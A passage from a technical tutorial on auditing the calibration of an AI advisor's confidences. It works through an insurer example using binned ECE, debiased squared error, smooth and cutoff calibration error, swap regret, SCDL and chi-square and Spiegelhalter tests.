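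Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured calibration error and can lower it. For any set of bins and any model whose confidence varies continuously, there is a possible pattern of outcomes for which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also measured the calibration error of an image classifier on 25,000 labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, but finer bins indicated that the true error was at least twice that.

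An auditor with 1,000 cases can't keep adding bins until the hidden gaps appear, because every extra bin adds noise. If the insurer split each of its five bins into four, a perfectly calibrated advisor would have an expected binned ECE of 0.043, twice the earlier figure and more than the 0.038 the insurer measured. No finite record can rule out hidden gaps without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence. The usual assumptions are that accuracy changes gradually with confidence or that it never falls as confidence rises.

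### Choosing the bins

Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into intervals of the same length, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of cases. The difference matters when confidences bunch together, as they often do near the top of the scale. For example, an advisor might state confidence above 0.9 for 900 of 1,000 claims and spread the other 100 evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. Equal-width bins of 0.1 would put the 900 claims in one bin, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. The other four bins would hold only 25 claims each, so chance alone would shift the share correct in each by 6 to 8 percentage points on average. Ten equal-mass bins would divide the 900 claims among nine bins, but the tenth would cover everything from 0.5 to 0.9, and opposite errors could cancel out there too.

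Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulation to measure the bias of these choices. They fitted two smooth curves to the outputs of each of ten image classifiers, one for how often the classifier used each confidence and one for how often it was right at that confidence. From each pair of curves, they calculated the true calibration error and drew 1,000 artificial data sets. They then estimated the error on each data set and compared the average estimate with the true error.

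Equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins throughout, although 15 equal-width bins are the usual choice in machine learning. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The best number of bins grew with the number of cases, so no fixed number suits every audit. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that the bias of the squared version of the estimate vanishes only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of cases, so eight times as many cases would call for twice as many bins.

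Roelofs and colleagues propose the monotonic sweep, which uses the data to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until the share of correct predictions falls from one bin to the next, then goes back to the last number of bins that had no fall. They reason that a model should be right more often when it is more confident, so a fall probably means that the bins have become too small to trust. In the simulations based on the real classifiers, the sweep's average absolute bias was about a third lower than that of the debiased estimate described below. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimate did better.

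These were image classifiers, and an AI advisor's accuracy may not always rise with its confidence. In the example of 0.82 and 0.88, the less confident recommendations were right more often. The sweep would treat that reversal as noise and stop before separating the two groups.

When an advisor uses only a few round numbers, it is usually best to give each number its own bin, so that gaps between confidence and accuracy at different confidence values can't cancel. Equal-mass bins would be awkward here because five bins of 200 would arbitrarily split the insurer's 250 cases at 0.75.

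### Isotonic regression

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same assumption to choose the bins' positions as well as their number. Their method, isotonic regression, finds the curve that fits the outcomes best among all those that never fall as confidence rises. The calculation is simple:

1. Sort the cases by stated confidence and find the share right at each value.
2. Wherever a higher value has a lower share right than its neighbour below, merge the two and use their combined share.
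3. Repeat until the share right never falls.

The result is a reliability diagram in which each flat stretch is a bin. The insurer's five shares (0.54, 0.64, 0.72, 0.79 and 0.90) already rise, so the method merges none of them. With the finer record, it would merge 0.82 and 0.88 at a share of 0.79 and hide the reversal, just as the hand-made bin did, but the merge would be visible as a flat stretch between those two values. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) treats flat stretches as a sign of poor reliability, and an auditor who sees a long one should check the raw shares within it.

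Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw bands to show how much of the curve's distance from the diagonal could be chance. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal. To make one, the auditor simulates outcomes many times as if every stated confidence were correct, recalculates the curve each time, and marks the range that contains, say, 95% of the results at each value. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows where the true curve may be. For the insurer, a rough 95% consistency band runs from 0.81 to 0.89 at a confidence of 0.85 and from 0.92 to 0.98 at 0.95. The observed shares of 0.79 and 0.90 fall outside these ranges. At 0.75 the band runs from 0.70 to 0.80, so the gap between 0.75 and the observed 0.72 could easily be chance.

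An auditor can also use the fitted curve to correct the advisor, by replacing each stated confidence with the curve's value. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the corrected confidences have zero calibration error on the data used to fit them. This holds however poor the advisor is, so the auditor can only tell whether the correction works by testing it on new cases.

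### Removing the bias from the squared error

Squared gaps are easier to correct for noise than absolute gaps. The squared, or L2, calibration error is the average of (E[y | v] − v)². Its simplest estimate is the calibration term of the Brier score, Σ (n_b/n)(v̄_b − ȳ_b)². For the insurer, this estimate is 0.0018. Its square root, 0.043, is a typical gap that gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does.

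The noise bias comes entirely from multiplying each case's error, y − v, by itself, which the simple estimate does in addition to multiplying the errors of different cases in the same bin. If the advisor is overconfident by g in that bin, each error averages −g, and the product of two independent errors averages g², which is what the auditor wants to know. This average is zero if the advisor is calibrated there. But an error multiplied by itself is positive even for a perfectly calibrated advisor, so including these products inflates the estimate.

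The debiased estimate leaves those products out. In the form that Sun and colleagues use, it is

T = (1/n) Σ_b [1/(n_b − 1)] Σ_{i≠j} (yᵢ − vᵢ)(yⱼ − vⱼ),

where i and j run over the cases in bin b. With one confidence value per bin, this amounts to subtracting ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1) from each squared gap before averaging. At 0.85, the insurer's squared gap falls from 0.0036 to 0.0030. At 0.55, it falls from 0.0001 to −0.0024, because a gap of one point is much smaller than chance alone would usually produce in 100 cases. The negative terms have to stay in the sum, since they offset bins where chance made the gap too large. The total is T = 0.00089, about half the simple estimate, and its square root is 0.030.

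Meteorologists introduced this correction, and Kumar and colleagues show why it helps when there are many bins. The simple estimate requires a number of cases proportional to the number of bins, while the debiased estimate requires only a number proportional to the square root of the number of bins. Going from 25 bins to 100 therefore quadruples the first requirement and doubles the second. The correction removes only the noise, so it doesn't reveal gaps that cancel inside a bin.

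### A confidence interval

Sun and colleagues build a confidence interval around T. When the advisor is clearly miscalibrated, the error in T shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side works. When the advisor is perfectly calibrated, T's variation around zero shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/n, so this interval no longer works. The usual interval can also include negative values, which are impossible for a squared error.

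Their procedure deals with both problems. For the insurer at the 95% level, it goes as follows:

1. Sort the cases into bins of equal width, here 0.1, and compute T = 0.00089.
2. Estimate the standard error for a miscalibrated advisor. With gaps g_b and weights w_b = n_b/n, it is the square root of [Σ w_b g_b⁴ − (Σ w_b g_b²)² + 4 Σ w_b g_b² ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)]/n, which comes to 0.00105.
3. Set the upper end at T + 1.96 standard errors, or 0.0029.
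4. Set the lower end at T − 1.96 standard errors if that is at least half of T. Otherwise use T/2 or T − 1.645 standard errors, whichever is lower, but nothing below zero. For the insurer this gives zero.
5. Decide whether zero itself belongs in the interval. It does if T is below 1.645 times the standard error that T would have for a perfectly calibrated advisor. That standard error is 0.00058, so the limit is 0.00095, and zero is included.

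Taking square roots gives a typical gap of 0.030, with an interval from 0 to 0.054. At the 90% level, the limit in the last step drops to 0.00074. T is above that limit, so the interval excludes zero and the auditor could reject perfect calibration. But the interval still includes every positive value up to 0.051, so the auditor could not rule out a trivial error.

Many researchers would instead use the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many new records drawn at random, with repetition, from the original record. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have when the calibration error was small. One reason is that a resampled record contains duplicates. Two copies of the same case always have a positive product, which brings back the bias that the debiased formula removed. The choice of method changed the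 conclusion about a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, whose estimated error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while the interval from Sun and colleagues' method ran from 0 to 8.3%, which includes zero.

The guarantee holds for large samples of independent cases, with confidences spread over the whole range and a number of bins that grows with the sample. Five round confidence values do not meet those conditions, so the insurer should treat the ends of its interval as approximate. The cases must also be absent from the model's training data. When Sun and colleagues mixed a classifier's training images into its test set, the estimated error fell, and with training images alone it was almost zero.

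An interval that includes zero does not show that the advisor is calibrated. If the cases are independent, the insurer's overall gap of 0.038 has a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.064, which excludes zero. The two results are compatible because squaring the gaps discards their direction, so T does not reflect that all five have the same sign. The noisy groups at 0.55 and 0.65 also make T less precise.

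### What to report

An ECE on its own is hard to interpret, because the reader cannot tell how much of it is noise or whether the advisor was over- or underconfident. The insurer's auditor could publish the reliability diagram with these figures:

| Item | Insurer's result |
|---|---|
| Binning rule | One bin per stated value |
| Cases | 1,000, from 400 conversations |
| Binned ECE | 0.038 |
| Expected binned ECE under perfect calibration | 0.021 |
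| Typical gap, debiased (root of T) | 0.030 (95% interval 0 to 0.054) |
| Signed calibration gap | +0.038 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.064) |

The interval is for the debiased squared error because Sun and colleagues have not yet extended their method to absolute gaps. The signed gap shows the direction of the miscalibration, and therefore what the insurer would have to correct.

The auditor should fix the binning rule before seeing the outcomes, because someone who chooses later could pick the bins that give the most flattering estimate. If the advisor uses many different values, it is worth repeating the calculation with half and with twice as many bins, recomputing the figure for perfect calibration each time. If the estimate rises no faster than that figure as the number of bins increases, there is little evidence that the wider bins were hiding calibration gaps. Measures that need no bins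 avoid this choice, but some require others. *V-ECE* (2026), for example, replaces the bins with a fitted curve, and its accuracy depends on the fit.

Both intervals in the table and the figure of 0.021 assume that the 1,000 recommendations are independent. If the advisor's errors within a conversation are positively correlated, the recommendations provide less information than 1,000 independent ones would, so the intervals are too narrow and a perfectly calibrated advisor would typically show a binned ECE above 0.021.

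## Measuring calibration error without bins

Suppose an advisor states a confidence of 0.49 for half of its recommendations, all of which prove right, and 0.51 for the other half, all of which prove wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.51 in both halves, so the ECE is 0.51. Changing each stated confidence by 0.01, to 0.50, would make the advisor perfectly calibrated and reduce the ECE to zero, because half of its recommendations were right.

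A measure that jumps like this is discontinuous, and binning does not fix this. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.50 separates the two groups, and the binned ECE is 0.51. With fifteen, both groups fall in the middle bin, and the binned ECE is zero. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* uses a nearly identical example to show that the result can depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

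### Distance from calibration

The same paper proposes to measure how far the stated confidences would have to move. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change that would make them perfectly calibrated:

distance = min E|v − g|,

where g stands for any perfectly calibrated set of confidences for the same cases. The new confidence may depend on anything about a case, so two cases that both had 0.85 may get different values.

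In the opening example the distance is 0.01. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that if any two different confidences are at least b apart, the distance is at least b/(1 + b) times the ECE. Here b is 0.02 and the ECE is 0.51, so the distance cannot be smaller than 0.02/1.02 × 0.51 = 0.01.

For the insurer's advisor, the distance is 0.038, the same as the ECE. Calibrated confidences must average 0.747, the advisor's overall accuracy, but its stated confidences average 0.785, so they must change by at least 0.038 on average. Replacing each stated confidence with the observed accuracy at that confidence changes them by exactly 0.038 on average.

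These two cases are unusually easy. In general, nobody can work out the exact distance from confidences and outcomes alone. Suppose an advisor states 0.4 for half of its claims and is right in 60% of them, and states 0.6 for the other half and is right in 40%. Two quite different situations would produce this record:

- The advisor confused two small groups of claims. In one tenth of all claims it stated 0.4 and was certain to be right, and in another tenth it stated 0.6 and was certain to be wrong. The rest were coin flips. Exchanging the confidences of the two small groups makes everything calibrated, and the average change is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
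- Every claim at 0.4 had a 60% chance of being right, and every claim at 0.6 had a 40% chance. There are no special groups to exchange, so the cheapest repair is to state 0.5 throughout, an average change of 0.10.

An auditor who sees only confidences and outcomes cannot tell these situations apart. She can estimate the lower distance from calibration, which is the smallest distance among the situations consistent with the record. Formally, it is the smallest average of |u − v| she can get by giving each pair (v, y) a new confidence u such that the pairs (u, y) are calibrated. The upper distance is the largest distance among those situations. According to *A Unifying Theory*, it is never more than four times the square root of the lower distance, so a lower distance of 0.01 still permits an upper distance of up to 0.4.

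An audit table also holds the claim type, the stakes and other context, but these rarely help an auditor find the exact distance, for reasons given in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026). If the auditor sorts the cases into groups in any way and sets each case's confidence to the share of its group that was right, the new confidences are perfectly calibrated. Finding the distance therefore means finding the grouping whose confidences are closest to the advisor's, and 20 kinds of claim already allow about 52 trillion groupings. Qiao proves that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. Estimating the distance from a sample is also difficult, because the number of cases required grows with the number of different kinds of case, and in real conversations almost every case is different.

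### Smooth calibration error

The smooth calibration error avoids the search over groupings. It is the largest average error that an auditor can find by weighting the cases with a function that changes only gradually with confidence:

smooth calibration error = max over w of (1/n) Σ w(vᵢ)(yᵢ − vᵢ).

The weights w lie between −1 and 1, and the weights at two confidences a and b can differ by no more than the confidences do, so |w(a) − w(b)| ≤ |a − b|. Without the second condition, the auditor could choose a weight of +1 wherever the advisor was underconfident and −1 wherever it was overconfident, and the result would be the ECE.

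In the opening example, the weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.51 × [w(0.49) − w(0.51)], so its largest value is 0.255 × 0.02 = 0.0051. The insurer's advisor was overconfident at all five values, so a weight of −1 everywhere gives its ECE, 0.038. This is the maximum because the smooth calibration error can never exceed the ECE.

*A Unifying Theory* proves that the smooth calibration error is between half and twice the lower distance from calibration. In the opening example, the error is 0.0051 and the distance is 0.01, so the error is close to its lower limit.

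Measuring without bins avoids arbitrary boundaries, but opposite errors at nearby confidences still cancel. In the earlier record with 150 cases at 0.82 and 150 at 0.88, where the less confident recommendations were right more often, the ECE was 0.14 but a single bin showed a gap of only 0.06. The smooth weights that maximize the measured error are −0.94 at 0.82 and −1 at 0.88, and they give 0.062, barely above the single-bin gap. This is reasonable as a measure of distance, since stating 0.79 in all 300 cases would make them calibrated with an average change of 0.06. But a reviewer deciding which of these claims to check would learn almost nothing from it about the reversal.

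### Computing the smooth calibration error

Only the weights at the observed confidences matter, even though the definition involves infinitely many weight functions. The calculation is therefore a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer maximises a weighted sum subject to linear limits. With 1,000 different confidences, there are 1,000 unknown weights and 499,500 pairs of weights to limit. Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, point out that limiting the 999 pairs at neighbouring confidences is enough, because if every neighbouring pair is within its limit, every other pair is too.

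The smooth calibration error also equals the lowest total cost in a problem of shipping goods along a line. Each confidence where the advisor was underconfident has a surplus of right answers, and each one where it was overconfident has a shortage. Shipping one unit of surplus a distance d along the confidence scale to fill a shortage costs d, and leaving one unit of surplus or shortage unmatched costs 1. In the opening example, a surplus of 0.255 at 0.49 travels 0.02 to fill the shortage at 0.51, at a cost of 0.0051. The insurer's record has only shortages, so nothing can be matched and the cost is the full 0.038.

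Hu and colleagues' algorithm solves this exactly in time proportional to n log² n, where n is the number of different confidence values. For a million values, that is about 400 million steps, ignoring constants, whereas a general-purpose solver would need at least a trillion. The insurer's advisor uses only five values, so an auditor could do the calculation by hand.

For auditors who still want to use bins, *A Unifying Theory* recommends shifting all the bin boundaries by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the binned ECE. The total is at least as large as the distance from calibration, so a small total is evidence that the advisor is close to calibrated. In the opening example, fifteen bins gave a binned ECE of zero. Adding the bin width would raise that to 0.067, which is above the true distance of 0.01.

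### What a small value guarantees

A small distance means that small changes to the advisor's stated confidences would make it calibrated. But users act on the original confidences.

Suppose a reviewer follows a recommendation when its stated confidence is at least 0.50 and does the opposite when it is lower. In the opening example, she follows all the recommendations at 0.51, which are wrong, and overrules all those at 0.49, which are right. She gets every case wrong, although the smooth calibration error is only 0.005. If she had always followed the advisor, or always done the opposite, she would have been right half the time.

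Rossellini and colleagues require a measure of calibration error to be testable and actionable. It is testable if an auditor can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable if a small value limits the loss from treating the stated confidences as true probabilities. The smooth calibration error is testable but not actionable.

The ECE, by contrast, is actionable but hard to test. Rossellini and colleagues prove that in a two-action decision like the insurer's, trusting the confidences leads to a loss at most the ECE above the lowest that any use of them could achieve. This assumes that the loss is τ for trusting a recommendation that turns out wrong and 1 − τ for rejecting one that turns out right, where τ is the confidence at which the two actions are equally good. On the insurer's scale, the limit is five times larger. But the ECE is testable only if the advisor uses a limited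 number of confidence values. When nearly every case has its own value, the record contains only one outcome for each, which is too few to estimate how often recommendations with that confidence are right.

More data would not solve this. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* states the result precisely for the squared ECE. If an advisor can state any value in some range around c, then for any estimation method and sample size, some pattern of outcomes makes the average estimate wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.85 that is 0.064, while the insurer's whole squared error is about 0.002.

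The same paper's rankECE works if accuracy doesn't fluctuate too much as confidence changes. The auditor sorts the cases by confidence, multiplies each case's error, y − v, by the next case's error, adds up the products and divides by n. Neighbours have almost the same confidence, so they serve as two cases from the same bin, much as in the debiased estimate, but the auditor doesn't have to choose bins. On average, the result never exceeds the true squared ECE and falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total of the gap's rises and falls across the confidence scale. With 1,000 cases and V = 0.5, the shortfall is at most 0.0015. That is small compared with the squared error of 0.04 for an advisor that is off by 20 points, but it is nearly as large as the insurer's entire squared error.

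### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure that meets both requirements, provided that people use the confidences in a sensible way. The cutoff calibration error is the largest total error over any interval of confidences, divided by the number of all cases:

cutoff calibration error = max over intervals I of |(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − vᵢ)|, summing over the cases with vᵢ in I.

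In the opening example, the interval that contains only 0.49 gives 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.255, so the measure detects the problem that the smooth calibration error misses. For the 300 cases at 0.82 and 0.88, the measure is 0.10, all of it from the 0.88 group. For the insurer's advisor, all the errors have the same sign, so the widest interval gives the largest total, again 0.038.

The measure uses intervals because many decisions depend on whether a confidence is above a threshold. The insurer's reviewer skips the check when the stated confidence is at least 0.80. If a higher threshold, t, would have been better, she should have checked the claims with confidence between 0.80 and t. On average, skipping one of them cost her 5 × (0.80 − share right) more than checking it. Every stated confidence in that interval is at least 0.80, so the extra cost is at most 5 × (mean confidence − share right), or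 five times the interval's calibration gap. Averaged over all claims, her avoidable loss is therefore at most five times the cutoff calibration error. The same argument works for a lower threshold.

For the insurer, this limits the avoidable loss to 5 × 0.038 = 0.19 units per claim, or 190 units for the 1,000 claims. The actual avoidable loss was 915 − 900 = 15 units. The limit is so much higher because it has to hold for every threshold. An insurer that knows its own threshold can calculate the loss directly instead.

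Rossellini and colleagues prove a broader version for any two-action decision. The extra loss compared with the best monotone rule, which changes its action at most once as confidence rises, is at most twice the cutoff calibration error, on the scale used above for the ECE. They consider other rules unrealistic, such as carrying an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. In 100 simulated data sets with a threshold of 0.35, low values of the cutoff calibration error and the ECE went with small avoidable losses, but the distance from calibration had a noisy and sometimes negligible relationship with those losses.

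The estimate is the formula applied to the record, and its error shrinks as the record grows. Rossellini and colleagues prove a margin for this error, but it is too conservative to be useful in a small audit. For 1,000 cases at 95% confidence, it is ±0.71. Like the binned ECE, the estimate is above zero by chance even for a perfectly calibrated advisor. With the insurer's confidences, such an advisor would show a cutoff calibration error of roughly 0.014 on average.

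### Swap regret

Cutoff calibration error leaves out the rules that change action more than once. To include them, researchers use swap regret, which measures how much better a person could have done by consistently replacing one action with another. For each action, the auditor collects the cases where the person took it and finds the single action that would have worked best in those cases. The auditor then adds up the improvements across all actions.

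The reviewer in the opening example can follow a recommendation or overrule it. She gets 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and she scores 0 every time. She would have scored 1 every time if she had overruled every recommendation she followed and followed every one she overruled. Her swap regret is therefore 1 per case, the largest possible.

The insurer's reviewer also has two actions. She skipped the check on 500 claims, for a loss of 415, and checking them would have meant a loss of 500. She checked the other 500, where skipping would have meant a loss of 850. Neither change would have reduced her loss, so her swap regret is zero, even though the advisor was overconfident. But the theory also covers decisions with more than two actions, up to one for each stated confidence. If skipping at 0.85 and skipping at 0.95 count as different actions, she should have replaced the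 first with a check, and her swap regret is the same 15 units as before.

When the reviewer can act differently at each stated value, low cutoff calibration error no longer guarantees low regret. For example, an advisor might state each of the ten values from 0.81 to 0.90 for 100 claims, alternating between overconfident by 10 points at 0.81 and underconfident by 10 points at 0.82, and so on up to 0.90. The ECE is 0.10, but neighbouring errors cancel in every interval, so the cutoff calibration error is only 0.01 and the smooth calibration error is 0.0005. The reviewer skips every check, and the 145 errors result in a loss of 725 units. The best monotone rule would check only the claims at 0.81, for a loss of 680. Checking the claims at all five overconfident values would reduce the loss to 600. The cutoff guarantee limits her avoidable loss to 100 units relative to monotone rules, but her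 avoidable loss relative to all rules is 125.

Such a regular zigzag is unlikely, but milder reversals could occur if, for example, an advisor used different methods for different types of claim and each method favoured different numbers. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that restricting the alternative rules assumes something about the advisor's errors that is hard to verify, and they want a guarantee against every replacement.

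They also prove that no testable measure can provide one for people who act on the exact stated confidence. When every claim has its own confidence value, someone could choose the perfect action for each claim in hindsight. Compared with those choices, following even a perfectly calibrated advisor appears to produce high regret, however long the record is.

### A smoothed decision loss

Bairaktari and colleagues get round this by changing how people use the confidences. If a reviewer rounds them before acting, each rounded value covers many claims, and hindsight can no longer pick the best action for each one. Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), is a smoothed measure of the regret that remains after rounding. The calculation has four steps:

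1. Choose a grid with steps of 1/m and round each confidence at random to the grid point just below or just above it, with probabilities that preserve its average. With m = 4, a confidence of 0.85 becomes 0.75 with probability 0.6 and 1.00 with probability 0.4.
2. Find the share right at each grid point.
3. For each possible threshold, find the grid points whose share right is on the other side of it from their confidence. Add up how far beyond the threshold those shares are, weighted by how often each grid point occurs and after subtracting an allowance of up to 1/m for rounding. Keep the largest total over all thresholds.
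4. Do this for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each m, take the larger of the total and 1/m, and report the smallest of these results.

A coarse grid distorts the confidences and a fine one leaves few cases at each point, so the last step balances these two errors. For the insurer's advisor, the result is 0.014 with m = 128, all of it from the 300 cases at 0.85. For the opening example, the result is 0.075 with m = 16.

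A person who rounds in this way and then takes the best action for the rounded value has a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL. This holds for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, regardless of the number of actions. In the opening example, the limit is 0.30. If the reviewer rounds to sixteenths, most of the confidences become 0.50, and her actual regret falls from 1 to 0.16. For the insurer, whose losses range from 0 to 5, the limit is about 0.28 units per claim, which is again much higher than the actual loss.

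Even with this guarantee, a reviewer with low regret can still lose a lot, as the zigzag advisor shows. Rounding to steps of 1/64 mixes neighbouring confidences, so the overconfident and underconfident claims become hard to tell apart. The reviewer's regret almost disappears because rounding has destroyed the information that would have saved her 125 units, but she still loses nearly as much as before. Few people will round at random by hand, so the software that displays the confidence would have to do it. Bairaktari and colleagues note that always rounding down gives the same guarantees, but then the measure is no longer continuous.

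Their simulations only partly support the measure. They extended the experiment of Rossellini and colleagues to 200 data sets and added a predictor whose probabilities they had reversed, so that the best correction was no longer monotone. For the original predictor, the SCDL, the cutoff calibration error and an ECE with ten bins were all closely correlated with swap regret, but the smooth calibration error was not. For the reversed predictor, the correlation with swap regret was still high for the ten-bin ECE, but it was moderate for the SCDL and disappeared for the cutoff calibration error. In samples of 1,000, the SCDL varied least from sample to sample in three of four settings. Part of that stability may come from its construction, since the SCDL can never be below the grid step that it selects. These results are all for a single decision with a threshold of 0.35.

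### Choosing a measure

The insurer's advisor states five confidence values, so its auditor can report the ECE and calculate the loss at the 0.80 threshold directly. The other measures are useful when an advisor states many different values or when its users' thresholds are unknown. The comparison below assumes that the advisor does not adjust its confidences to suit the measure.

| Measure | Estimable from a finite record? | What a small value guarantees | When to choose it |
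|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Only with few confidence values, or if accuracy changes gradually with confidence | Little avoidable loss in any decision | The advisor uses a few round numbers |
| Distance from calibration | Not from confidences and outcomes alone | Small changes would make the advisor calibrated | As a standard for judging other measures |
| Smooth calibration error | Yes | The lower distance is small, but decisions with a sharp threshold can still go badly wrong | The advisor uses many values, and the question is how far off they are |
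| Cutoff calibration error | Yes | Little to gain from moving a threshold | People act above or below thresholds that the auditor does not know |
| SCDL | Yes | Little swap regret in any decision, for people who round first | Many users face different decisions, and software can do the rounding |

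## Testing whether the gap is more than chance

The insurer's advisor has a binned ECE of 0.038, but a perfectly calibrated advisor with the same stated confidences would show about 0.021 by chance. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) points out that the ECE shows how large an error is but not whether chance alone could explain it, so an auditor also needs a hypothesis test.

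The null hypothesis is that the advisor is perfectly calibrated. Under this hypothesis, if the cases are independent, each claim can be treated as having probability v of being right, where v is the stated confidence. Some claims at 0.85 may be nearly certain and others doubtful, as long as their probabilities of being right average 0.85. The auditor picks a statistic and finds its p-value, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated advisor would produce a value at least as extreme. By convention, she rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05. This assumes that she fixed the number of cases in advance and tests only once, because repeated testing makes her more likely to reject a true null hypothesis.

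### Three tests on the insurer's record

The simplest test uses the overall gap. A calibrated advisor would be right in 785 of the 1,000 cases on average, the sum of its stated confidences. The variance of that number is the sum of v(1 − v), which is 153.5, so its standard deviation is 12.4. The advisor was right 747 times, and

z = Σ(yᵢ − vᵢ) / √Σvᵢ(1 − vᵢ) = −38/12.39 = −3.07.

The negative sign means fewer right answers than stated, so the advisor was overconfident. The p-value is 0.002.

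The second test compares expected and observed numbers at each confidence level. The auditor squares each difference, divides it by the variance at that level, and adds up the results.

| Stated confidence | Expected right | Proved right | Variance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55 | 54 | 24.75 | 0.04 |
| 0.65 | 97.5 | 96 | 34.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 187.5 | 180 | 46.88 | 1.20 |
| 0.85 | 255 | 237 | 38.25 | 8.47 |
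| 0.95 | 190 | 180 | 9.50 | 10.53 |
| All | 785 | 747 | 153.5 | 20.3 |

If the advisor is calibrated, the total approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, one for each level. A total of 20.3 has a p-value of about 0.001. The gap at 0.95 contributes more than the larger gap at 0.85 because outcomes vary less when the advisor is nearly always right.

David Spiegelhalter proposed the third test in 1986. It compares the Brier score with the score that a calibrated advisor would expect, which is the average of v(1 − v). For the insurer, these are 0.1794 and 0.1535. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

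Z = Σ(yᵢ − vᵢ)(1 − 2vᵢ) / √Σ(1 − 2vᵢ)²vᵢ(1 − vᵢ) = 25.9/6.44 = 4.02,

with a p-value of about 0.00006. A positive Z means that the Brier score is worse than the stated confidences imply. The factor 1 − 2v gives errors more weight the further the confidence is from 0.5, and this record has its largest gaps near the top of the scale.

Each test can miss some kinds of miscalibration. Suppose the advisor had been underconfident by 20 points at 0.65, overconfident by 10 points at 0.85 and exactly calibrated elsewhere. The 30 extra right answers at 0.65 would cancel the 30 missing ones at 0.85, so the overall test would give z = 0. Spiegelhalter's Z would be 1.86, which is not significant, because gaps of opposite sign also partly cancel in this test. The chi-square total would be 49.9, which is very strong evidence of miscalibration. Spiegelhalter's Z also gives no weight to miscalibration at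 a confidence of 0.5.

The chi-square test ignores the direction of the gaps, so it is poor at detecting a small gap that is the same at every confidence level. If the advisor had been overconfident by 2.5 points at all five levels, the overall test would give z = −2.02 (p = 0.04), but the chi-square total would be only 5.6 (p = 0.35). None of the three tests can detect errors that cancel among cases with the same stated confidence, such as overconfidence about injury claims and underconfidence about motor claims. Detecting errors tied to features of the case requires a separate test.

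### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

When an advisor states many values, the auditor has to group them before she can compare the expected and observed numbers of right answers. The 1980 Hosmer-Lemeshow test does this for logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. For each group, the auditor squares the difference between the two numbers, divides the square by the expected number of right answers and again by the expected number of wrong ones, and adds the two results. She then adds up the sums for all the groups. With one group per stated value, the total equals the 20.3 above.

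Sun and colleagues give the reference distribution as a chi-square whose degrees of freedom equal the number of groups minus two. Subtracting two applies when the model was fitted to the same data used to test it. The insurer's advisor never saw the audited outcomes, so the auditor should set the degrees of freedom to the full number of groups.

The result depends on the grouping. In the example with gaps of 20 and 10 points, putting all confidences between 0.6 and 0.9 in one group would reduce the statistic from 49.9 to zero. The insurer's real record is less sensitive to the grouping because all its gaps have the same sign. Its p-value is 0.001 with five groups, 0.0002 with two groups split at 0.80, and 0.003 with a single group.

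### Simulating the outcomes

Many statistics have no convenient reference distribution, but an auditor can still get a p-value by simulation, using the same idea as the consistency band on a reliability diagram:

1. Keep the stated confidences and draw a new outcome for each case, which is 1 with probability v and 0 otherwise.
2. Calculate the statistic for this artificial record.
3. Repeat this, say, 9,999 times.
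4. Count the artificial records whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000.

This works for the ECE, the smooth calibration error or any other measure, as long as the auditor treats the artificial records exactly as she treats the real one, including any rule for choosing bins. For the insurer, a calibrated advisor would have a binned ECE of 0.038 or more in about one record in 40, so the p-value is about 0.025. A common variant, consistency resampling, first redraws the confidences from the record and then draws the outcomes.

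### T-Cal

Lee and colleagues designed T-Cal for advisors that state a different confidence in nearly every case. Its statistic is almost the same as the debiased squared error T:

Σ_b (n_b/n) [ (ȳ_b − v̄_b)² − (1/n_b²) Σ(yᵢ − vᵢ)² ],

where the inner sum covers the cases in bin b. As in T, the subtracted term removes the bias that noise causes.

Simulation alone cannot replace this correction, because without the subtraction a miscalibrated advisor can have a lower average score than a calibrated one. For example, in bins of ten cases with a stated confidence of 0.80, the squared gap averages 0.016 if the advisor is right 80% of the time but 0.015 if it is right 85% of the time, because outcomes vary less at 85%. A test that rejects calibration when the score is large would then be less likely to reject it for the underconfident advisor than for the calibrated one.

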